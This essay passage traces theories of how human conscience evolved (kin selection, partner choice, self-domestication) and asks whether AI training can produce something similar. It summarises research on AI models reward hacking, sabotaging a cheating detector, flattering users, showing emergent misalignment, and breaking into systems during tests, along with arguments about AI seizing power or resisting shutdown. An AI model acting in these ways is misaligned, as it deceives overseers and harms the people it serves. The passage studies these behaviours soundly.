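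Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of this kind describe a society sliding towards disaster, each change reinforcing the next, with hardly any opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and perhaps reverse the trend, as they have with earlier technologies. He is probably right that many would try. But much of their past success came from strikes, and people whom machines have replaced can't hurt their former employer by striking. They would do better to resist while firms and governments still need them.

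People may not get much warning before machines replace them in firms. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the human share of the workforce falls smoothly if mixed teams of people and machines work better than either alone. But if mixing works badly, all-human firms can disappear suddenly once machines become slightly cheaper. The pay of human coordinators can also rise for a while before it falls, so high wages wouldn't prove that their jobs were safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people could keep the legal right to switch a system off but find it too disruptive to use, if hospitals and banks depended on the system and nobody remembered how to run them without it. Keeping backup systems and trained staff would reduce that danger.

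If the optimists are right and a few human owners stay in charge, those owners would still need to breathe, and most of them would presumably have a conscience. But an owner could order machines to do something vile without needing any plasterer, clerk or soldier to go along with it.

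## Where did human conscience come from?

A plasterer who refuses to wall up a tenant may lose his job. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when the people who carry them leave more surviving children, so we might expect it to have removed scruples as harmful to their holder as his. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed several ways the benefits of scruples could have outweighed the harm. Each works only under certain conditions, which also suggest where we shouldn't expect a conscience to develop.

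### Relatives and returned favours

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* states his rule as

*rb* − *c* > 0,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is how closely related they are. It is ½ for full sisters and ⅛ for first cousins. Suppose a woman shares her food in a famine. This lowers the number of children she can expect to raise by one, and it raises her sister's number by three. Then ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, so selection favours sharing. If she shares with a cousin instead, ⅛ × 3 − 1 = −⅝, and selection works against it.

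Hamilton's rule accurately predicted when altruism would evolve in an experiment with evolving robots (*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*). Kin selection explains why parents look after babies, who can offer nothing in return. The babysitter's distress at a screaming baby probably has the same origin, although the baby isn't hers.

Robert Trivers, an American biologist, argued in 1971 that selection can also favour helping people outside the family if they are likely to return the favour. If *w* is the chance that they will, and the returned favour is worth as much as the original, selection favours helping when *wb* > *c*. For example, if the giver loses 1 by sharing a meal and a hungry neighbour gains 5, selection favours sharing when the chance of an equally valuable meal in return is above one in five. The two traders who stay honest because they will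 meet again follow the same logic, but selection can favour such behaviour without anyone working out the benefits. *Socially Enforced Nepotism* combines the two ideas in a model where people reward each other for being generous to relatives they share. Selection can then favour a good deal of generosity even between distant relatives.

### Choosing partners

Trivers's theory mostly concerns people who are stuck with each other. *A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) starts from people who can leave, and compares them to reef fish that visit smaller "cleaner" fish to have parasites removed. A cleaner sometimes cheats by eating the client's mucus instead, and the client then swims off to another cleaner. The cheat loses business even though the client isn't trying to punish it.

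Being able to leave a partner also affects how people divide what they produce together. Two hunters might catch 10 kilos of meat together but only 1 kilo each alone. The stronger one demands 8 kilos. If there is nobody else to hunt with, the weaker one is better off accepting 2 than leaving. But if a man in the next valley would split the same catch equally, the weaker hunter can get 5 from him, so the stronger one must offer about as much or hunt alone. Baumard and colleagues conclude that partner choice favours fair shares when people have equally good alternatives and can switch partners easily.

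Some present-day foragers live this way. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people who quarrel often just move to another camp. A Chenchu man in India usually has only two or three other groups to join, so if he is known for bad behaviour, he may find that none will let him stay for long. Baumard and colleagues also give the example of New York's diamond dealers.

On their account, people lose partners if they offer too little and get exploited if they offer too much. Roberts (2013), in *Competitive morality*, replies that mutual benefit is only part of the explanation. People compete to be chosen as partners, so being more generous than others can be an advantage. This would help explain why people give more than fairness requires.

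### Why not just pretend?

Partner choice doesn't obviously require a conscience. A selfish hunter who wants partners could share fairly whenever somebody might find out and cheat the rest of the time.

Baumard and colleagues answer by comparing two people someone might work with. Bob and Ann have both been reliable so far, Bob because it suited him and Ann because she cares about treating people fairly. Ann is the better choice because she is less likely to cheat when cheating would benefit her. So if people can tell the two apart, they will choose to work with Ann more often.

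The economist Robert Frank had made a similar argument about blushing in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). A blush can embarrass someone by giving away a lie, but being known as somebody who blushes can be a great advantage, because others will trust that person with things they would never leave with a good liar.

The argument depends on how well people can tell who has a conscience. Suppose Ann's conscience makes her pass up chances to cheat that would bring her 10 units of food a year, and that being trusted is worth 50. If nobody can tell her from Bob, who has no conscience, she loses the 10 and gains nothing. Her conscience leaves her better off only if it raises her chance of being trusted by more than 20 percentage points, because 20 per cent of 50 is 10.

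People seem to have some of this ability. Baumard and colleagues describe a study in which 122 pupils from six school classes played an anonymous dictator game and then guessed what their classmates had given. Their guesses were better than chance, especially for friends and for classmates they disliked. In another study, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and $1 million. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose the boy, so someone who calculates well can still be found out if others see him calculating.

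Bob also has to judge correctly every time whether anyone is watching. If he gains 1 from each successful cheat and would lose 200 if exposed, he should cheat only when he is more than 99.5 per cent sure of getting away with it. Ann doesn't have to make this judgment. But her advantages shrink as Bob gets better at predicting who will find out, and they disappear if he no longer needs partners.

### The pressure and the motive

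If this is right, selection favoured people whom others wanted as partners, and it did so partly by making them care about others for their own sake. The evolutionary reason for caring is easy to confuse with a person's own motive. People like sweet fruit because sugar kept their ancestors alive, but a child who wants a peach isn't thinking about survival. Similarly, a hotel clerk who writes to the owner of a lost wallet may simply feel sorry for the owner.

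Conscience can outlast the conditions that produced it, whereas a purely strategic concern for reputation would stop restraining people once they had nothing to gain from a good reputation. Conscience restrains people in a large city, among strangers who will never choose them as partners, and it may restrain a ruler who no longer needs anybody's good opinion.

Rewarding good behaviour doesn't guarantee a good motive. Baumard and colleagues suggest that people at first shared fairly out of selfish calculation, and that genuine concern came later, when they competed to be the most reliable partner. The process could have stopped at the selfish stage, and in some people it more or less did, judging by clever psychopaths who behave well in company. Anyone who trains an AI system by rewarding its conduct faces the same uncertainty about its motives.

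### Getting rid of bullies

While the accounts so far explain why people would want good partners, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm focused more on how they treated bad ones. In most other primates, strong males can dominate the rest and father more young. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* summarises Boehm's view that, among nomadic foragers, weaker men joined together to frighten, expel or kill anyone who tried this. Language let them plan, and weapons let them kill even the strongest man in his sleep. This works only if the weak can overpower the strong together without much individual risk. In *Moral Origins* (2012), Boehm argued that people who had absorbed the group's rules and were ashamed to break them stayed out of trouble and left more descendants.

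The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that such killings caused a broader change by reducing reactive aggression, the tendency to lash out when provoked. Farmers who breed only from their calmer animals get tamer herds, and he thinks our ancestors did much the same to themselves by executing violent men. Supporters of this "self-domestication" idea point to changes in the skeleton. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists lighter bodies, shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between the sexes, all of which also tend to appear in domesticated animals. Softer, cooked food could explain some of these changes.

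Wrangham dates the change to the last 300,000 years, or about 12,000 generations. That is long enough for a very weak pressure to have a large effect, so executions could have mattered even if they were rare. If half the population carried a gene that makes men quick to attack, and carriers left 0.1 per cent fewer children than everyone else, only about six people in a million would still carry it after 12,000 generations (0.999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006).

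But any other steady selection pressure of the same size would have worked as well as executions. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reviews nine explanations, including women's preference for gentler men. He says a good explanation must show why violent men began to leave fewer descendants, and why this happened in our species but not in other early humans. In a passage quoted in *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution*, he also admits that nobody can calculate how often executions took place.

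A calm temper isn't the same as a conscience. Men need self-control and cooperation to plan the massacre of a village, just as they do to plan the killing of a bully in his sleep.

### Needing each other and fighting others

The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks the decisive change was how our ancestors got food. According to Wrangham's *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Tomasello and his colleagues think new ecological problems favoured people who cooperated to solve them. If I can't hunt large animals without you, I have a stake in your staying alive. Tomasello uses a formula from Roberts that looks like Hamilton's, *sb* > *c*, where *s* is the size of my stake, *b* is your benefit and *c* is what I give up. If every unit of benefit to you is eventually worth 0.2 to me, I gain by giving up 1 unit of food that is worth 10 to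 you, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. This doesn't require kinship or exact repayment, but my stake disappears once I can replace you.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich give culture a larger part. Groups had different norms, and those with more cooperative norms grew, won wars, attracted newcomers or were imitated. Over many generations, people who learned norms easily and felt bad about breaking them did better in such groups, so culture also changed which genes spread. This requires groups to stay different. Marriage between groups tends to erase their genetic differences, but cultural differences can last because newcomers can adopt the local customs.

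Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009) estimated that differences between neighbouring groups make up about 0.5 per cent of genetic variation but 8 per cent of cultural variation. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the general form of Hamilton's rule doesn't require family ties, so these figures can roughly take the place of *r*. An act that helps the group but harms the person who does it would then need a benefit about 200 times as large as the harm to spread genetically, but only about 12 times as large to spread as a custom.

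Folklore hints at how institutions shape feelings. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke compared the stories of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that those with more trade and money told more stories featuring trust, guilt, shame and moral rules that apply to everybody. His evidence that markets caused this is only tentative, but the pattern fits the finding that people who buy more of their food make fairer offers to strangers.

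Competition between groups may also have favoured hostility to outsiders. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated small bands whose members could be generous or selfish towards their own band, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Generosity alone died out because selfish members exploited it, and hostility alone died out because fighting is dangerous. The two traits could spread together because hostile bands started wars and bands with many generous fighters won them. The simulated populations tended to settle into either frequent war between generous bands or peace among selfish but tolerant people. This result comes from a simulation, and archaeologists disagree about how common war was among early foragers. If it is even partly right, the loyalty of Battalion 101's men to each other and their indifference to their victims may have a common origin.

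### Sixty societies

If conscience evolved to support cooperation, people everywhere should approve of cooperating. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), looked for exceptions in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies chosen to represent the range of human cultures. They searched 3,460 paragraphs for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour and recorded whether people considered each one good or bad. People considered the behaviour good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire an open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

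| Behaviour | Societies where the accounts mention approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Bravery | 53% |
| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 15% |

The low figures probably reflect what anthropologists happened to write down, since no society condemned any of the seven. But the test was rather easy to pass, because a mention of "property rights" counted as approval. Curry and colleagues also couldn't measure how strongly people held a rule or which one they followed when two conflicted.

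Their list also includes going to war to defend one's group, taking revenge, and not stealing "from your group at least". So the study gives good evidence that people everywhere value cooperating with someone, but much less evidence that they think they owe anything to outsiders. The psychologist Paul Bloom added in a published comment that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care how others treat the dead, and when they are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig, it is not because he is bad at cooperating.

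### Chimpanzees and small children

Warneken and Tomasello (2006) had an adult drop a clothes peg out of reach, or walk into a closed cupboard with his arms full, while 18-month-old children watched. Nearly all the children helped at least once, without praise or reward. They rarely helped when he had thrown the peg away on purpose. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also handed over objects he was reaching for, but didn't help with the harder problems. Some willingness to help is therefore probably older than our species.

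Chimpanzees seem less interested in sharing. Joan Silk and colleagues (2005) let them choose between food for themselves alone and the same food plus an equal portion for a neighbour, and they showed no preference, although Victoria Horner and colleagues (2011) found a preference for sharing using a different method. Katharina Hamann, Warneken and others (2011) found that three-year-olds often evened out an unequal split of toys when they had worked together to get them, but less often when they had found the toys lying there. Working together made no such difference to chimpanzees. These results support both Tomasello's account and partner choice. Warneken, in *From partner choice to equity*, sees a gap in the partner choice account, because human fairness can also put a person's need ahead of what he has contributed.

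The best-known evidence from babies has become doubtful. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Bloom showed infants a wooden character struggling up a hill. A second character pushed it up and a third pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports an attempt to repeat this in 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 567 infants analysed, aged five and a half to ten and a half months, 49.34 per cent preferred the helper, about as many as random choice would produce.

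Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have since tried a different test. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, they showed infants puppet shows over Zoom and found that the infants looked longer at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. The preference became unreliable when a puppet acted out of character one time in five. Woo and colleagues add that pooled results, including earlier failures, still show a preference for helpers.

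These infants were older and the task was different, so both results could be correct. But a result from 567 infants in 37 laboratories is hard to dismiss. Looking longer at a nice puppet is also very different from feeling guilty. The toddler results are better evidence, though by 18 months children have had plenty of time to learn from their parents.

### Which accounts can be true together?

Most explanations of human conscience can be true at the same time. A woman might feed her sister because of kin selection, share fairly with her hunting partner because he could leave, and keep her temper because her great-grandfather's generation killed the men who didn't. Kin selection and group selection are partly different ways of describing the same process, and biologists still argue about which is more useful.

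The accounts disagree on narrower points. Baumard and colleagues think fair people benefited from their fairness over their lifetimes, while Choi and Bowles think generous fighters were individually worse off for their generosity and spread only because their bands won. Wrangham thinks that taming violent men had to come early, whereas Tomasello gives more weight to the need for partners. Some of the remaining disagreement is over definitions. *Questioning origins* (2025) argues that each account depends on what its supporters count as morality, such as certain emotions or rules for cooperating.

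All of them involve speculation about the past. A conscience leaves no fossils, and today's foragers are an uncertain guide, since many trade with farmers, use metal tools and live on land nobody else wanted. What we can say with more confidence is that the models need certain conditions. Apart from kin selection, which works even for a helpless baby, most of the accounts rely on several of these:

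- **Repeated contact.** People met again, or met others who had heard about them, so that a favour or a betrayal could affect them later.
- **Similar strength.** Nobody could safely ignore all the others. Weapons and alliances helped, because they made the strongest man easier to kill.
- **Visible character.** People could learn something about each other's motives from faces, hesitation, gossip and years of shared meals.
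- **Mutual need.** Each person did better with partners than alone and couldn't easily replace them all.

An emperor with a loyal army may meet none of these conditions. If he still has a conscience, he inherited part of it from ancestors who did meet them and learned the rest from other people who had a conscience.

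## Could AI training produce something like a conscience?

An AI system learns from an enormous amount of text by people with consciences, and its developers then reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others. Either process might produce something that works like a conscience, even though the system has no ancestors who depended on hunting partners. It would then keep a rule even when nobody would find out. Whether it would also feel guilt is a separate question that matters less for the safety of the people it deals with.

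### Four kinds of training

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from the earlier ones, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* explains (Lambert, 2026). In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each token is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If it gave "sorry" a probability of one in four, the penalty is 2, and if it gave one in two, the penalty is 1. The formula has no term for kindness or honesty, but a model can't predict apologies well without picking up something about when people apologise.

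Developers then continue in the same way with selected examples of good answers. This is still imitation learning, which has a limit. According to a guide from PyTorch, a machine-learning software project, a chess program that copies Magnus Carlsen's moves can reach his level but not pass it.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely, including any step that was a cheat. The score can come from people, from an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests), or from another AI model that compares the answer with written principles. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes argues that each kind of training produces its own kind of bad behaviour:

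| What training rewards | What Byrnes expects to go wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 urged a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Meeting the letter of the goal by any means | OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
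| Approval from another AI model | Trickery where the judge is out of its depth | Models that make their work look more successful than it is |

Byrnes says he relies on other people's reports of how the models behave, and his labels describe that behavior without explaining its causes. Developers also mix these methods, so one model can show several of the faults.

### Learning from people who have a conscience

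Most human writing takes the moral baseline for granted. Characters in novels feel guilty, and people write to newspapers to complain about cheats. But the training text also includes swindlers' emails, which the model has to predict. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to imitate both Ann, who shares fairly because she cares, and Bob, who shares only when somebody might notice. It doesn't push the model to become like Ann, except that people like her may be more common in the text.

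A person can learn to predict what swindlers will say without becoming one, but a language model produces text by predicting it, so the choice of training text is unusually important. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters by pretraining fairly small models on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about AI systems behaving badly made the models' answers worse, while extra documents about them behaving well cut the share of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent.

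Training on a small amount of bad text can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of that text. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) took models that already behaved well and trained them further on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On eight open questions about other subjects, the retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

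The best control experiment kept the same bad code but changed the request, so the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version didn't turn nasty, so the code by itself can't have caused the change. A likely explanation is that in human writing, someone who secretly hands over dangerous code is usually bad in other ways too, and training made the model more like that sort of character. The model seems to have learned how human traits go together, so that changing one also changed others. This could help developers, since training a model in one kind of decency might make it more decent in other ways, but one careless set of examples can also undo a lot of good training.

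### Approval and character

People chose hunting partners partly by character, and raters who compare a model's answers do something similar. They see two answers, A and B, and pick one. Developers then train a second model to give each answer a score *r*, so that the chance of a rater preferring A is

1/(1 + e^(*r*_B − *r*_A)).

Suppose somebody asks about a hopeless business plan, and raters prefer the flattering answer to the honest one 60 per cent of the time. A scoring model trained on those preferences would score flattery about 0.4 higher than honesty, and training would push the language model towards flattery even though raters chose honesty 40 per cent of the time. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called such a scoring model "just a vibe check" and said that language models soon learn to game it.

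Hunters had years of shared meals to tell Ann from Bob, while a rater has only a few paragraphs, and an honest answer often looks just like one written to please. But developers can test a model with thousands of staged temptations and examine its internal activity, which no hunter could do to a partner. These tests work less well if the model recognises them as tests.

Some developers try to train a character directly. They describe it in writing, have a model answer questions in that character, and train on the results. Sharan Maiya and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models and eleven characters. When users tried to talk the models out of character, the trained characters held up better than ones that came only from written instructions. The method worked for both a deeply caring character and a malevolent one, so whether the character is good depends on who writes the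 description.

Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three larger open models as they played 275 roles. They found a main direction in this activity that separated the usual helpful assistant from stranger characters. A similar direction existed before the models were trained as assistants, when it was associated with human roles such as consultant and coach. Developers therefore seem to start from a character that the model learned from people. But long, emotional conversations could push the models away from that character, after which they were easier to lead into harmful answers. A person's character can also give way under pressure, as Milgram's volunteers showed, though few people take on a different character because a conversation becomes upsetting.

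### When only the result counts

A model can pass an automatic check by cheating. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where they knew cheating was possible. One trick was to end the test program early with a signal that normally means success.

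After the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on human preferences then made it behave well in chat, but not in longer tasks where it worked by itself. One would expect roughly the same pattern from a person who behaves well only where they think they are being watched.

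The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was allowed. It still cheated, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the class on computer security, the character that the act seemed to imply mattered more than the act itself. The method is useful, but developers need to know where the cheating might happen.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness

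In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes asks how an AI could do something as hard as founding a company or inventing a new science. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones, and he thinks only two explanations work. One is that the AI imitates skilled people, and since most people aren't ruthless, an AI that imitates them isn't either.

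The other is search, in which the AI looks for whatever actions will achieve its goal. Those actions can include lying or theft unless the goal rules them out, and even then the goal's meaning tends to change. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and an AI whose goal is to make a person happy may drug him by force. *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, which Byrnes published in July 2026, gives a harmless example. A student evolved a program to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, and it won by learning to play moves so far away that the opposing program crashed.

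From there the argument goes as follows:

1. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond anything in human writing.
2. Imitation can't take it there, so it would have to rely on search.
3. Search is ruthless unless the designers build in something that prevents this.
4. Nobody yet knows what to build in.

He expects developers to replace language models rather than change them to rely on search, but it makes little difference to him which they do. He isn't claiming that intelligence as such is cruel, because he thinks humans search too, and that evolution gave them social instincts that keep most of them from being ruthless.

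### What approval reward adds

The main instinct Byrnes has in mind is approval reward. Suppose I am talking to Zoe and have her attention. If she seems pleased with me, I feel good, and if she seems annoyed, I feel bad. I then come to have the same feelings when Zoe is absent and I only imagine what she would think. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes guesses that people think about how others see them perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. He thinks pride in following norms comes from this drive, and that the drive is weak or missing in sociopaths.

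A robot's owner might try to copy this by pressing a reward button whenever she sees the robot follow the rules. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules. For example, a robot babysitter might comfort a crying baby on 80 evenings out of 100. The parents see it do so on 40 of those evenings and press the button each time. On another five evenings, it shuts the nursery door, and they press the button because the house is quiet. The goal "comfort the baby" predicts 80 rewards, 40 of which never came, and misses the five for shutting the door. "Seem to comfort the baby when the parents are paying attention" correctly predicts all 45, so training would reinforce that goal.

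Parents, too, praise children only for what they notice. But according to Byrnes, a child's reward comes from inside his own head and responds to his thoughts, while the robot's button responds only to what its owner sees. A boy who thinks of taking money from his mother's purse pictures her face and feels bad at once, even if she is in another town.

Approval reward is still a hypothesis. Byrnes places it in groups of brain cells that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified. A reader of *Social drives 2* said she was very sensitive to other people's opinions but felt almost no guilt, which suggests that approval reward may not be enough for a conscience. Byrnes suspected that she felt guilt without recognising it, and she only partly agreed.

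Even if he is right about people, the drive might fail in a machine. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he admits that when he is tempted to lie, he stops because he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might be so sure of escaping detection that it would never imagine this. It might also alter people's brains to make them admire it. But he also notes that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. He went back and forth for a long time on which side is right.

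Evolution also had a great advantage over programmers, because it could test slightly different drives in vast numbers of people over thousands of generations and keep whatever worked. Developers can't afford to train a large model millions of times, so they write the reward by hand. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) tried selection on a small scale. They had groups of twelve language-model agents give each other resources that doubled in value when given. The richer half of each group survived and passed their strategies on to newcomers. Under this same selection pressure, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous over the generations, while groups of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

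Marissa Weis and colleagues (2026) trained agents from scratch in a repeated version of the game that the Greek prisoners played, where each player gains by cheating a partner who cooperates. Agents that met a varied mixture of opponents learned to adapt to each one during play. This adaptability made them easy to extort, and when two such agents tried to extort each other, they ended up cooperating. Like the honesty of the two traders, this cooperation requires no concern for anybody, and it would give the agents no reason to spare someone too weak to hurt them.

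### Does the human part last?

Many researchers expect motives learned from human text to survive further training. A reader of Byrnes's February essay made a good argument for this, noting that people also search for ways to reach their goals, and have invented everything from writing to rockets without most of them becoming ruthless. If a model can imitate how people pursue goals over months and years, it might go beyond its training text while keeping their scruples.

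Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe before and after he spends a month studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the learning in between. He asks us to imagine millions of models in a sealed virtual world for thousands of years. To build a science of their own, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, errors would pile up. If they kept what achieved results, those results would increasingly shape them, and the influence of human text would fade.

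The last step is the weak point, because human civilisation has also long kept what worked, and people still have consciences. But each new generation of people is born with the same instincts, and nothing in the sealed world would renew what the models had learned from people.

How quickly the human part fades depends partly on how much a model learns from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), Byrnes estimates that even if reinforcement learning took half the computing used in training, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information. In his made-up example, imitation raises a model's chance of solving a problem from practically zero to 0.1 per cent, which takes 322 doublings. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90 per cent, which makes the model useful but takes only about 10 more. He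 thinks imitation gives models some niceness, which reinforcement learning dilutes. He argues that if so little reinforcement learning already causes obvious trouble, more of it is a bad sign.

A reader objected that the amount of information is a poor measure of danger. Which pastry a certain bakery sells is information too, while a model's goals may take up very little, so the reader thought a small amount of reinforcement learning could change the part that matters. Byrnes largely accepted this.

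The experiments on cheating give each side some support. Training for results damaged the model's character, as Byrnes would predict. But the damage matched human ideas of what a cheat is like, and it mostly disappeared when cheating was allowed, which would be odd if the model were only pursuing its score. At present, human ideas seem to shape even how models go wrong, but nobody knows how well that influence would survive more training for results.

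### Refusing without human motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic about language models than Byrnes, although he says in *Steve Byrnes’s Shortform* that he agrees with about 90 per cent of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current methods produce a tangle of strange drives that happened to score well in training. Natural selection, similarly, favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. In their view, such an AI would most want a world that people would find worthless, and a superintelligence could bring it about.

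Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, answers that natural selection couldn't aim people at genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty means early in training, so developers can aim training at that concept. (He wrote this shortly before joining Anthropic.) His main reply, though, is that an AI could have strange drives and still be safe.

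Carlsmith separates caring about outcomes from refusing certain acts. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible might tell one now to prevent five later, while an AI that refuses to lie wouldn't, even if it foresaw that it would tell the five itself. Carlsmith thinks even an AI with perfect human goals would have a reason to take over the world, since it could then do more good. People therefore need AI systems that reliably turn down chances to seize power, resist being switched off or deceive their users. The refusal has to outweigh what the AI hopes to gain, just as the builder's conscience had to outweigh the £1,000 he could save.

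Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. Yudkowsky and Soares would see a flaw that superintelligence could turn into a disaster. Carlsmith asks whether schmonesty and honesty differ in any situation the AI will actually meet, and whether the difference would be dangerous there. For comparison, programs that recognise cats make mistakes no person would make, yet they are reliable enough to use on new pictures.

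The comparison is imperfect, because an AI working hard towards a goal searches for plans, and some will get around its scruples, while cats don't search for pictures that will fool the program. An AI that won't lie, for example, may mislead people with true statements. Carlsmith calls this one of the biggest problems for his approach. He also warns against making a prohibition absolute, because an AI that had to avoid any risk of saying something false might say nothing useful.

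Refusal also has to be very reliable. If an AI turns down each chance to do serious harm with a probability of 99.9 per cent, and it gets 1,000 independent chances, it will turn them all down only 37 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the probability is 99.9999 per cent, it will turn them all down 99.9 per cent of the time. Giving the AI fewer such chances would also help, and Carlsmith wants developers to do this as well as make refusal more reliable.

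Anthropic evidently hopes its own models will have a conscience but would rather not depend on it. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 describes a good character at length. It also lists a few things Claude must never do, and for now it ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other ethical values.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky asks only for "a significant chance of there being any survivors", not perfection, and he thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably tell us how to get that chance. He and Carlsmith disagree largely about whether good behaviour in safe tests will carry over to the first situation in which an AI could really seize power. Carlsmith thinks it might, but he too finds it extremely dangerous to rely on this with AI systems smarter than people. He hopes that earlier, weaker systems can help find a better approach.

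## Do today's AI systems hold back where most people would?

Researchers have given language models many of the same games and temptations they gave people. In the summer of 2026, some models also had the chance to harm real strangers while working on difficult tasks. The models mostly looked kinder than people in the games, but some behaved much worse in the tasks.

### Dividing money

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to play the dictator game with $10. Most of them usually gave half, well above the human average of 28 per cent, and when they didn't split the money equally, they tended to give more than half. Only Qwen tended to keep the money more often than the others.

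Small changes in wording could have a large effect. Gemini was far more generous when the sum was given in "BTC" than in "Bitcoin", although the two mean the same thing. It also became more generous as the amount grew, while people tend to become less generous.

The models give up nothing when they make these gifts, because a language model can't spend $10 and presumably doesn't want to. An equal split therefore doesn't show what a model would sacrifice to be fair, whereas a person's gift does.

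### Answers from the textbook

A model may also give the expected answer because it has read about the game, whether or not it cares about the other player. Its training text almost certainly includes many of the papers economists have written about the dictator game over the decades, along with other writing that calls an equal split fair. A prompt about dividing $10 with a stranger looks like the beginning of such a text, so "$5 each" is a likely continuation. Later training probably favours that answer too, since people who rate answers seldom prefer the greedy one.

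*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open models for this kind of restraint. Copies of each model played against each other, and a model counted as matching people if its average fell within a range based on human experiments.

| Behaviour | People | Models that matched |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution to a shared pot | about 50% | 8 of 11 |
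| Contribution in the tenth round | about 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Cooperation in the Greek prisoners' game, played ten times | 20–50% of rounds | 0 of 12 |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Gifts in the dictator game | 28% | 0 of 12 |

Seven of the eleven models contributed more to the pot in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same, and only one contributed less, as people usually do. The decline among people is well known, so models that were just repeating the literature would have shown it too. Perhaps they chose an amount that sounded reasonable each round and had nothing like the irritation that makes people cut back when others don't do their share.

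Punishment often raises people's contributions, but the chance to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The falls tended to be larger in models that punished more, and contributions did not change in the two that never punished.

To test whether models were calculating or remembering how people play, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 of the 100 points. Anyone who wants points should then refuse less than 40. Only one model used that threshold, and it was the only one whose developers had trained it specifically to reason. Another refused offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37. People have roughly the same threshold in the ordinary game, so the model seems to have applied a remembered human threshold where it no longer made sense. A third accepted every offer, even one of 10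 points.

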